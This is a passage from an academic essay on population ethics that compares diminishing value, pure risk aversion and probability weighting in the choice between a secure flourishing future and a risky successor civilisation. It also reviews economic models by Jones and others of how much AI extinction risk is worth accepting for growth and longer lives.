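| Value diminishes with population | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Linear value, pure risk aversion | 5% | 52.5% |
| Linear value, r(p) = p² | 5% | 22% |

A person who would accept 5% quality for certain but demands a much higher chance of success is averse to risk. If they give the same percentage for both, they probably think extra population has diminishing value.

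This test cannot detect every kind of diminishing value. Under MacAskill and Assadi's bounded total utilitarianism, more total wellbeing is still always better, so someone who holds this view ranks sure outcomes as an ordinary total utilitarian does and would also accept 5% quality. Choices between sure outcomes reveal diminishing value only if value diminishes at different rates for different things, such as population and quality.

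**Allais-type choices.** As Pettigrew explains, Maurice Allais described a set of options in 1953 and invited readers to agree with preferences that no assignment of utilities can produce. A similar test for civilisations offers two separate choices:

| Option | Extinction | Common-sense eutopia | Twice its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
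| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of extinction replaces an 89% chance of eutopia in both options. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a change common to both options does not affect which is better. Anyone who maximises expected value or expected utility should therefore prefer B to A exactly when they prefer D to C, so diminishing value and pure risk aversion both lead to consistent answers. For example, someone with the function n/(n + 1) prefers the larger prize both times, while someone whose function has a much lower ceiling might prefer the safer option both times.

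With linear value and r(p) = p², the answers change. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so the person prefers the certain eutopia. But C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02, so the same person prefers the gamble on the larger civilisation. An extra 1% risk of extinction matters much more to this person when the alternative is safe than when extinction is likely anyway. Choosing A and D is therefore a sign of probability weighting.

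If the chance of reaching a civilisation 20 times the size rises from 10% to 20% and failure means extinction, the gamble's expected value doubles, whether value is linear or diminishing. With r(p) = p² and linear value, the gamble's worth quadruples, from 0.2 to 0.8. Offering the same exchange at different starting odds can reveal this difference. Suppose a person can give up two percentage points of their chance of common-sense eutopia to add one point to their chance of the larger civilisation and one to their chance of extinction. A risk-neutral person with value n/(n + 1) loses slightly from this exchange and should refuse it whatever the starting odds, as should someone with linear value and utility v/(v + 1).

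Someone with linear value and r(p) = p² may accept or refuse the same exchange depending on the prospects they start with. If they are certain of the eutopia, the exchange reduces the worth of their prospects from 1 to 0.98, so they refuse. If they have an even chance of the eutopia or the larger civilisation, it increases the worth from 5.75 to 5.92, so they accept.

Tests with risky choices can therefore identify probability weighting, but they cannot distinguish diminishing value from pure risk aversion. If choices between certain outcomes cannot distinguish them either, it is unclear what the remaining disagreement is about.

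### Whether value can be measured without gambles

On Forethought's scale, pure risk aversion is impossible, because the scale uses gambles against extinction to define how good each future is. Someone might say that the best feasible future is a thousand times as good as common-sense eutopia, yet prefer the eutopia to a coin toss between that future and extinction. On Forethought's scale, the eutopia would still be worth more than half as much as the best future. The scale's definition of value applies only to moral views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Choosing A and D in the Allais test violates one of those axioms, independence, so someone who makes those choices has no value function of this kind.

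Beckstead and Thomas note that philosophers understand expected value in two ways. Some think there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another, independent of any gambles. Others define "how much better" by the ranking of gambles. The intuitive way for diminishing value to explain refusing a gamble is that a larger prize would make things better, but not by much. This explanation works only on the first view. On the second, amounts of value just summarise which gambles are worth taking, so it is close to circular to say that a gamble is not worth taking because value diminishes.

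In *Lessons from economics*, Broome calls the assumption that risk to a person's good is neutral "Bernoulli's hypothesis". On this assumption, one unit of benefit for sure is exactly as good for a person as even odds of two units or none. Utility is then u = aw + b, where w is wellbeing, a is a positive constant and b is any constant. In his 1738 discussion of the St. Petersburg paradox, Daniel Bernoulli showed that risk to money need not be neutral, but he seems to have assumed that risk to wellbeing is. Broome finds that assumption implausible. Even if a day is good in proportion to the hours a person spends thinking about philosophy, an hour for certain may well be better than a coin toss for two hours or none.

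Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not require the hypothesis. Broome quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 remark that one could square the numbers on their utility scale and say that the person maximises the expected square root of the new numbers. Similarly, one person might say that a civilisation's value is the square root of its size and maximise expected value, while another might say that value is proportional to size and maximise the expected square root of value. They would make the same choice in every gamble over size.

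### The Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark dispute

Economists have debated the same problem for individual wellbeing since John Harsanyi proved a theorem about it in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's good and the general good satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Under these assumptions, a sum of individual utilities represents the general good. Harsanyi took this sum to be total wellbeing, and thought the theorem proved utilitarianism.

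Amartya Sen objected that these utilities only represent rankings of gambles. If wellbeing is some other function of the same rankings, a sum of utilities is not a sum of wellbeing. Harsanyi replied that it would be an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" to use people's utilities in every moral calculation and refuse to call them welfare. John Weymark later formalised Sen's objection. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without examining it further, while those working on utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it.

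Broome thinks Harsanyi could have made a better argument. On a plausible analysis, one amount of wellbeing is greater than another if it counts for more when the two conflict. Suppose a guaranteed outcome is better for someone than a coin toss between a better outcome and a worse one. The possible loss seems to count for more than the possible gain, which suggests that the loss is larger. This is weak evidence by itself, because the risk might be what makes the coin toss worse. But by Harsanyi's theorem, the utilities used to compare risky options for one person also determine how to balance one person's gain against another's loss. Their use for both purposes is stronger evidence that they measure wellbeing.

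That argument gives less support to a scale for the value of whole civilisations. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed population, so it does not show how much good adding people does. Someone could accept that gambles measure each person's wellbeing and still doubt that they measure how much better a civilisation 20 times the size would be.

Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, extends Sen's position by constructing a separate measure of welfare. On this account, utility combines welfare with the attitude to risk in welfare, and Harsanyi's theorem assumes without justification that society is neutral about such risk. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers attempts to defend Harsanyi with the formal theory of measurement. Weymark finds the defence by Broome and Mathias Risse inadequate on normative grounds, although it identifies a feature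 of expected utility theory that Sen and Weymark had missed.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, suggests that much of the dispute is about words. A cubic parcel "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide if "big" refers to the length of a side, but not if it refers to volume. Ordinary usage settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" had the same defect before the 1940s, when people could say which lives were better but their words did not pick out a single scale for how much better. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale that gambles provide, and Sen's question of whether that scale really measured well-being had no definite answer.

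The phrase "twenty times as good" may be just as indefinite when it describes civilisations. If so, Forethought's definition is a legitimate way to make it precise, and diminishing value and pure risk aversion are two descriptions of the same view. But then the definition is not evidence that common-sense eutopia is close to the best possible future in any further sense.

### Measuring value by adding separate goods

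Greaves describes three ways to construct a scale of wellbeing without using gambles. If happiness is all that matters and comes in distinct levels, one could count the levels between two states. One could also look for a natural quantity in the brain that determines happiness, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron, although nobody knows whether a suitable quantity exists. The third way is to find goods that contribute to a life independently of each other and choose the scale on which their contributions add up. Greaves doubts that familiar goods such as health, education and house size are independent enough for this.

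Separate civilisations may be a better case, such as identical societies in different galaxies that never affect each other. If each adds the same value to the world whatever happens elsewhere, 20 of them are 20 times as good as one, and we can establish this without considering a gamble. Someone who agrees but will not risk one society for a 10% chance of 20 is averse to risk and does not think that extra societies add less value.

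A believer in diminishing value can use a similar method. Suppose some unrelated goods are equally valuable and their values add up, such as the survival of different animal species on distant planets. If growth from size 1 to size 2 is exactly as good as saving one of these species, and so is growth from size 2 to size 4, each doubling adds the same amount of value. Value is then logarithmic in size, without any assumption about risk. The method works only if the value of the species is independent of the size of the civilisation, the kind of condition that Greaves finds hard to satisfy.

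Measuring value by adding up separate goods is awkward for bounded total utilitarianism. The view ranks sure outcomes by total wellbeing, so the natural additive scale is total wellbeing itself, which has no ceiling. On that scale, value is linear in wellbeing and the view's ceiling expresses an extreme aversion to risk, whereas on Forethought's scale the ceiling is a limit on value. Arrow's point applies to both scales, since one could square the additive numbers and combine them by a different rule to get the same ranking. A defender of the view can reasonably say that addition, like expected utility, is only a convenient way to represent the ranking.

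Some differences between the explanations remain even if value cannot be measured apart from gambles. Probability weighting is still distinct from the other two, because it can produce choices in the Allais test that no utility function allows. The break-even probabilities for bounded or concave functions also stay the same, whether the function describes value or utility. But the claim to be risk-neutral about value loses its substance, because on a scale defined by gambles everyone who satisfies the axioms is risk-neutral, including the most cautious.

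Forethought applies the axioms to an impartial ranking of prospects, not to one person's preferences, so the claim that a secure eutopia is better than a 10% gamble can still be true or false for everyone. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, observes that beliefs about how good outcomes are can be hard to separate from beliefs about how to weigh risks, because separating them requires a scale of value that is independent of risk. But Russell adds that we can assess fanaticism without separating them, by asking directly whether some sure good is better than a tiny chance of any finite good, however large.

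Diminishing value is easiest to distinguish from risk aversion in theories that rank certain outcomes differently from the linear view. If a civilisation with 20 times as many people, each with half the wellbeing, would be worse than common-sense eutopia, then extra population is worth less than the linear view implies. No attitude to risk can explain the difference, because both outcomes are certain.

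## Theories of population and quality on which value diminishes

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, defends theories on which extra population has diminishing value. Many people think population growth is worth more when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on those already alive. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, explains this idea by analogy with endangered species. People go to great lengths to save the last few members simply because so few remain, and the value of an extra person may likewise depend on how many people there are. Grill (2015) reads Hurka's article as an attempt to find a place in axiology for the value of humanity's survival.

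### Variable value views

Philosophers call these theories variable value views. The simplest version gives a civilisation the value

V = w × g(N),

where w is the average lifetime wellbeing of its members and N is the number who ever live, as a multiple of common-sense eutopia's population. The function g rises with N, is concave and has a ceiling. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a theory of this form in 1989.

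One example is the function g(N) = N/(N + 1). It is almost a straight line when N is small, so doubling the population from 0.01 to 0.02 nearly doubles the value. The view then behaves like total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total wellbeing. The function flattens as N grows. Doubling the population from 100 to 200 adds only about 0.5% to the value, so the view behaves like average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing.

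The compromise aims to avoid the worst results of both. Sider illustrates the problem with average utilitarianism using an example from Derek Parfit. Adam and Eve, alone in the world, each have a wellbeing of 100 and could create 100 people with a wellbeing of 99 each. This would lower the average to about 99, so on average utilitarianism it would make the world worse, even though the new people would have excellent lives and harm nobody.

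Total utilitarianism has the opposite fault, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019) reports Parfit's claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Suppose people in common-sense eutopia have a wellbeing of 10 and a life at 0.01 is barely worth living. A successor civilisation with 20,000 times the population, all at 0.01, has 20 times the eutopia's total wellbeing. A total utilitarian would give up the secure eutopia for a 10% chance of this successor. With g(N) = N/(N + 1), the eutopia has a value of 5 and no population at 0.01 can have a value above 0.01, so the eutopia is better than even a guaranteed successor.

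These figures are for the future civilisation alone. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove that variable value views have quite different implications when a large enough population exists whatever we choose (discussed below).

### Views that remain linear in numbers

Two other departures from total utilitarianism do not give extra population diminishing value. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It applies a concave function to each person's wellbeing and adds up the results. If the function is the square root, raising a person's wellbeing from 10 to 100 multiplies that life's value by only about 3.2. But each additional person at 10 adds the same value, however many people there already are. A civilisation with 20 times the population and the same quality of life is therefore 20 times as good, so the break-even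 probability p* is 5%, as on the linear view.

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a constant from each person's wellbeing before adding. With a critical level of 4, a life at 10 contributes 6, a life at 4 contributes nothing and a life at 3 makes the world worse. This rules out the successor civilisation of barely tolerable lives, because it would have a large negative value. But Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that a similar problem returns just above the critical level. A population more than 600 times the size of the eutopia's, with everyone at 4.01, would be better than the eutopia. The view also makes a gamble on quality more attractive, because a rise in wellbeing from 10 to 100 multiplies a life's contribution by 16 instead of 10.

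### A gamble on better lives

A successor civilisation might have better lives, not just more of them, and Shiller's case for artificial replacement relies partly on this possibility. Suppose the human future has N = 1 and an average wellbeing of 10, while the successor has N = 20 and an average wellbeing of 100. If value is average wellbeing multiplied by g(N) = N/(N + 1), the human future is worth 10 × 1/2 = 5 and the successor is worth 100 × 20/21 = 95.2. The break-even probability is 5/95.2, or about 5%.

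If the successor had the same average wellbeing as the eutopia, p* would be 52.5%. In general, p* on a variable value view is the figure for population alone divided by the ratio of the successor's average wellbeing to the eutopia's. MacAskill's 10% chance is therefore enough if the successors' lives are more than 5.25 times as good as the eutopians'. If their lives could be a million times as good, a 1 in a million chance would be more than enough.

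Tarsney and Thomas also describe a more general variable value view, V = f(w) × g(N), where f is any smooth function that rises with average wellbeing. This definition allows f to have its own ceiling. The table gives p* for a secure eutopia against three possible successors, where failure means extinction. The last row uses the bounded total utilitarianism that MacAskill and Assadi describe, in which n is total wellbeing measured in eutopias.

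| View | 20 times the population | 10 times the quality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, N × w | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Prioritarianism, N × √w | 5% | 32% | 1.6% |
| Critical level of 4, N × (w − 4) | 5% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Average utilitarianism, w | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Variable value, w × N/(N + 1) | 52.5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Variable value with a ceiling on quality, w/(w + 10) × N/(N + 1) | 52.5% | 55% | 29% |
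| Bounded total utilitarianism, n/(n + 1) | 52.5% | 55% | 50% |

Only the last two views require odds much better than 10% for all three successors. Two separate ceilings give less reason to keep the eutopia than a single ceiling on total wellbeing does, because a civilisation halfway to each of two ceilings has only a quarter of the greatest possible value. Anyone who relies on a variable value view to refuse the gamble therefore needs a reason to think that quality also has a ceiling and that common-sense eutopia is reasonably close to it.

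### Reasons for a ceiling on quality

In a 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality, Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for 300 years. Everything bores her, and she chooses to stop taking the elixir and die. Williams argued that a person with a settled character would eventually exhaust whatever gave them reason to go on living. A person could avoid this by changing character repeatedly, but then it is unclear why the earlier self should look forward to the later self's life. If Williams is right, more years cannot raise the wellbeing of a human life without limit.

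The argument depends on human psychology, which a successor need not share. An engineer could presumably design a mind that never tires of anything. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom discusses a limit that might still apply, which he calls "interestingness". Even beings who never felt bored might run out of objectively interesting things to do, and their lives might then be less good than they seemed from the inside.

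Mogensen describes a similar idea from Hurka's later work on perfectionism, the view that excellence in art, science and other pursuits is good in itself. On Hurka's "single-peak" principle, the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain has the most value, and the value of repetitions falls to zero. If the range of possible achievements is limited, a civilisation that lasts long enough will use it up. This fits the secure future well in one respect, since MacAskill's eutopia already has complete scientific understanding and would leave a successor no discoveries to make.

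A more capable successor might produce art or philosophy that no human could. Parfit thought that the highest achievements lie in the future, and that people who care about such goods would care most about them. On that view, a gamble on a greater mind could be very attractive. Mogensen also thinks that excellence differs from wellbeing. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement overall if it had ended after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979, because his later films are not as good as the earlier ones. But it is hard to believe that additional happiness could make things worse in this way. Even if the value of achievement is limited, the value of happiness may not be, and by Bostrom's earlier argument even a small component that grows without limit can dominate the comparison.

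### Duplicate lives

Value might also diminish when lives repeat one another. One participant in Tremlett's symposium asked whether a great many identical lives are worth as much as the same number of very different ones. If copies add little, a limited number of people could realise most of the value any future could have. This matters particularly for digital successors, because software is easy to copy exactly.

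Suppose there are K kinds of good life, each new life is equally likely to be of any kind, and only the first life of each kind adds value. After M lives, the expected number of kinds that have appeared is about

K × (1 − e^(−M/K)).

This function is concave and has a ceiling at K. If the eutopia contains as many lives as there are kinds, it realises about 63% of the possible value, and p* for a civilisation 20 times the size is also about 63%. If there are a thousand kinds for every life in the eutopia, p* falls to 5.05%, just above the 5% that a linear function gives.

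The result depends on how finely one divides lives into kinds. If lives could differ in 1,000 independent yes-or-no respects, there would be 2^1000 possible lives, or about 10^301. Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster was 10^38 simulated people at a time, so even a civilisation of that size would not need to repeat a life. Common-sense eutopia comes near the ceiling only if the view also discounts lives that are merely similar, as Forethought's *The Saturation View* does with its limited range of valuable experiences. Discounting similar lives is harder to defend than discounting exact repeats. Two couples who fall in love in different cities have similar experiences, but few would say that the second couple's happiness is worth less because of the first's.

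If only exact copies are discounted, a successor civilisation made up of a billion copies of one contented program might be worth little more than a single copy. This discount gives no reason to refuse a gamble on a successor whose members differ from one another.

### One being with all the resources

At the symposium, MacAskill argued that even average utilitarianism can be roughly linear in resources if there is one possible being whose wellbeing rises in proportion to the resources it receives. A civilisation could create this being, which MacAskill called "Mr Utility Monster", and give it everything. This would raise the average by the monster's wellbeing divided by the number of people who have ever lived. Outcomes would then be ranked as they are under total utilitarianism, with every value divided by a constant.

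The same strategy gets around a ceiling on the value of population size. Suppose a successor keeps its population at the eutopia's level but uses 10^22 times the resources, and each member's wellbeing rises in proportion. On the variable value view, g stays at 1/2 while w rises by a factor of 10^22, so p* is 1 in 10^22, the same as on the linear view. The diminishing value of extra people means only that the successor should spend its resources on fewer, better lives.

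Williams's argument applies if the monster's wellbeing grows through indefinite life extension. A being with a fixed character might exhaust its reasons for living long before it had used the energy of many stars. A being that kept changing might be better described as a succession of different people. If so, its wellbeing would be spread over many lives, the average would not rise, and the variable value view would discount the later lives. Such a monster is a counterexample only if it can remain the same individual and keep gaining from more life at an undiminished rate. Its wellbeing might also grow in intensity, which neither boredom nor personal identity limits.

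### Humanity's survival as a value in itself

Some philosophers value the survival of humanity for reasons that do not depend on how many people will live. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to prevent extinction. The first is to maximise the number of happy lives. The second is that humanity has "final value" (it is valuable for its own sake, not just because it is useful to someone), and the right response to this value is to sustain humanity.

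Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes Frick's remark that people can cherish, protect or respect something of final value without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns's example is the Great Sphinx of Giza, which someone can want to last for future generations without wanting more Sphinxes. Since people die, humanity is more like a forest, which needs new trees to survive but need not grow larger. Frick adds that we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not merely surviving.

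This is close to what the argument against the gamble requires. If humanity's flourishing survival is all that matters, common-sense eutopia already has the full value, and no larger civilisation is worth any risk of extinction. A mixed view is more plausible. Suppose survival is worth 1 and wellbeing adds 0.05 for each eutopia's worth. The secure future is then worth 1.05. A successor civilisation 20 times the size is worth 2 if it inherits the value of humanity's survival, so p* is 52.5%. If it does not inherit that value, it is worth only 1, and the secure future is better than even a guaranteed successor. But across 10^22 stars, the value of wellbeing would far exceed the value of survival unless it also had a ceiling.

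According to Frick, humanity is special because of capacities such as language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Finneron-Burns argues for the importance of such capacities with a case called "the Stupid Virus", in which an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. Human bodies survive, but most of what people value about humanity is gone. Uploaded minds or conscious AI systems could have these capacities too, so if the capacities are what counts, such successors could inherit what is special about humanity. Bostrom accepts this, and defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise counts as part of humanity any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

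That answer weakens the case for the secure future, because humanity's value would then survive even a failed gamble if the AI systems that displaced humans went on to reason, make art and flourish.

Finneron-Burns rejects the answer and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this account, a world of intelligent machines without humans is no better than one where humans have simply died out. To explain why bodies matter, Finneron-Burns borrows a distinction from Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos which species has these capacities, but it matters to us that our own kind has them. This gives humans a reason to refuse the gamble, but it does not show that the successor's world would be worse from the impartial standpoint that an axiology describes.

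The philosopher G. A. Cohen's conservatism offers a less partial defence. As Mogensen explains, Cohen thought people should be biased towards keeping existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something better. Cohen took this to conflict with maximising the good, but Mogensen sees no reason why a ranking of outcomes could not give weight to the survival of particular valuable things. A successor could then be better in every other respect and still not make up for the loss of humanity.

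Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves this protection. Cohen's bias applies only to things that are valuable on the whole, and humans are capable of great evil and indifference to evil. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Human activity also threatens other species, which conservatives have the same reason to protect. These doubts are weaker for common-sense eutopia than for a secure future that resembles the present.

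### The Sadistic Conclusion

The main objection to variable value views comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed in 2000 that they can favour adding people with bad lives over adding people with good ones. Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. For an example, start with common-sense eutopia at N = 1 and an average wellbeing of 10. With g(N) = N/(N + 1), the value of any civilisation is its total wellbeing divided by N + 1, so the eutopia is worth 10/2 = 5. Now compare two additions, neither of which affects the people already there:

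| Addition to the eutopia | Total wellbeing | N | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| A tenth as many people again, at −1 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 20 times as many people again, at 1 | 30 | 21 | 1.4 |

On this view, adding lives that are worse than nothing is better than adding lives worth living. The lives worth living might be the modest but happy lives of digital minds, and creating those minds alongside a flourishing humanity would then destroy most of the value of the future.

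Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, prove that no choice of g, the weight given to population size, avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. They consider all views on which a population of n people, each with wellbeing a, has the value g(n) × (a − c), where g is positive and never falls as n grows, and c is a fixed reference level. Setting c to 0 gives variable value views, while a positive c and a linear g give critical-level views. The proof also assumes that the wellbeing of any fixed group makes almost no difference to the ranking of populations once enough people have joined at some other level.

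Sider's "geometrism" violates that condition and avoids both conclusions. It ranks the people with good lives from best off to worst off, counts the first person's wellbeing in full, and divides each later person's by another factor of r, a number slightly greater than 1. It treats bad lives in the same way, starting with the worst. If r is 1.01, any number of equally good lives is worth less than 101 times as much as one of them, yet an extra good life always makes the world better. The drawback is that geometrism favours inequality. In Greaves's example, Jim has a wellbeing of 100 and Bob has 20. Moving 40 units from Jim to Bob would leave both at 60, but geometrism counts this as a loss because it gives the best-off person the most weight. Sider did not endorse the view and offered it only to show that diminishing value need not make extra good lives bad.

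The best reply for a variable value view is that the Sadistic Conclusion compares two changes for the worse. Adding nobody is better than either option in the table, so the conclusion does not recommend creating miserable people. If it is bad to add a vast number of people with poor lives, some loss must be worth accepting to prevent it. On the figures above, it would be better for everyone in the eutopia to lose a tenth of their wellbeing, which would leave a value of 4.5, than for the 20 extra populations to exist. Adding a small number of slightly bad lives is a smaller loss still, so someone who accepts the first trade has little reason to find this one shocking.

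The reply will not persuade anyone who denies that the larger addition is bad. Greaves asks how adding people who are glad to be alive and hurt nobody can make things worse.

Survey evidence shows some sympathy for judging populations by their average. Mogensen and colleagues found that, in concrete examples, people without philosophical training tended to approve of adding miserable lives to an even more miserable population if this raised its average. They rated the same principle slightly bad when asked about it in the abstract, at 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. These unstable answers are weak support for either side, and they concern populations that are already miserable.

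Someone who only wants to keep the secure future does not have to accept the Sadistic Conclusion. Bounded total utilitarianism ranks outcomes that are certain by total wellbeing, so adding good lives is always better than adding bad ones. It also limits the combined value of quality and numbers, which avoids the utility monster problem. However, it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. With the function n/(n + 1), a 10% chance of a successor civilisation with 20,000 times the eutopia's population and lives barely worth living is worse than the secure eutopia, but the gamble is better if the chance of success is above 52.5%.

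## Two models of AI risk with diminishing benefits to people

The Stanford economist Charles Jones and Bostrom have each modelled how much risk of human extinction to accept in return for what AI might bring. In Jones's model, people benefit less from each addition to their consumption, and in Bostrom's they benefit less from each additional year of life. Neither model covers whether the value of adding people diminishes as the population grows, so both apply to MacAskill's gamble only indirectly.

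Both give their answers as a cutoff, the highest extinction risk worth accepting. The cutoff is 1 − p*, where p* is the break-even probability of success. Both also describe the curvature of benefit as risk aversion, although it could equally express diminishing value.

### Economic growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue the rapid development of AI and when they should stop. The working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), starts with a society that chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. A person with consumption c has the utility

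u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

or ū + log c if γ (gamma) is 1. This is the family of functions in *The Economics of p(doom)*, with γ in place of θ and an added constant ū. Death has a utility of 0, and ū makes life better than death. If γ is greater than 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. Utility then approaches ū but never exceeds it, even with infinite consumption.

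Jones sets ū using the value Americans place on their lives. They value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. If today's average consumption is set to 1, the utility function is 7 − 1/c when γ is 2. An average American then has a utility of 6, which is already six-sevenths of the maximum. When γ is 1, the function is 6 + log c, which has no maximum.

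The best policy is to run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk of extinction. With log utility, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption must first grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. With γ = 2, consumption needs to rise only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, the total risk is about 2%.

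These results depend heavily on how dangerous the AI is. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never turn the AI on, even with log utility.

### One cutoff step by step

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting AI either raises growth to 10% a year or kills everyone immediately.

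The calculation adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, giving less weight to later years. With Jones's figures, the time discount, births and deaths combine into an effective discount rate of 2% a year, so a benefit of 1 every year from now on is worth 1/0.02 = 50 in total. The steps for γ = 2 are as follows.

1. If everyone had the maximum utility of 7 from the start, the future would be worth 7 × 50 = 350.
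2. Utility today is 1 below the maximum. With 2% growth, this shortfall shrinks by 2% a year on top of the 2% discount, so its total cost is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. The future without AI is worth 350 − 25 = 325.
3. With 10% growth, the shortfall costs only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3. The future with successful AI is worth 341.7.
4. The break-even probability is 325/341.7 = 95.1%, so the cutoff is 4.9%.

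Infinite consumption would remove the shortfall at once and make the future worth 350. The break-even probability would then be 325/350 = 92.9%, and the cutoff would rise only to 7.1%. An important reason the cutoff is so low is that consumption would grow even without AI. If consumption instead stayed at today's level forever without AI, that future would be worth 6 × 50 = 300, and the cutoff for infinite consumption would be 14.3%.

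The table gives Jones's cutoffs for three values of γ, with γ = 1.01 standing in for log utility. The last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

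When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility and justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. The published article has somewhat lower cutoffs than the working paper. Summarising the article's results in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives a cutoff of 2% or less for 10% growth when γ is 2 or 3.

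A ceiling on the benefits of consumption matters less to people far below it. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a utility of 5, or 71% of the maximum. If they would otherwise stay at that level, they should accept a risk of up to 29% for infinite consumption, twice the figure for an average American. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poorer countries may therefore be more willing than rich ones to take the risk. Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person.

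In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner similarly find that with bounded utility, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk were unavoidable. Only unbounded utility overturns this result, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

### Longer lives raise the acceptable risk

The ceiling on the value of consumption matters less if AI also lengthens lives. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years, and with γ = 2 the cutoff for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. In the calculation above, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5% because people survive to enjoy more of the future. This raises the maximum value of the future from 350 to 7/0.015 = 466.7. Subtracting a shortfall of 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 8.7 leaves 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458,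 or 29%.

Almost all of the increase comes from survival. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the future would be worth 438.1 and the cutoff would still be 25.8%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". An extra year of life at a utility of 6 adds 6, however many years came before it, but extra consumption can add at most 1 to a year that already has a utility of 6.

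Concern for the distant future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers the discount rate so that the effective rate without AI is 0.55%. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, the cutoff then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the effective rate with AI is 0.05%, and the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

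Part of this effect comes from population. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth, and the model sums everyone's utility with no upper limit. Jones also gives an example without that growth, in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% to achieve this.

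A ceiling on total wellbeing would restore some caution. Suppose the value of the future is U/(U + k), where U is the total in Jones's model and k is set so that the future without AI is worth half the maximum. The cutoff for 10% growth with deaths halved then falls from 29% to 14.5%, and the 91.2% cutoff falls to 45.6%. No benefit of AI could raise the cutoff above 50%. Someone who caps each person's utility but not the number of years people live may still accept very large risks.

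Jones warns that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for treating the two differently: a population can replace those who die only if some members survive. People's willingness to risk their own lives may therefore overstate how much risk humanity should accept.

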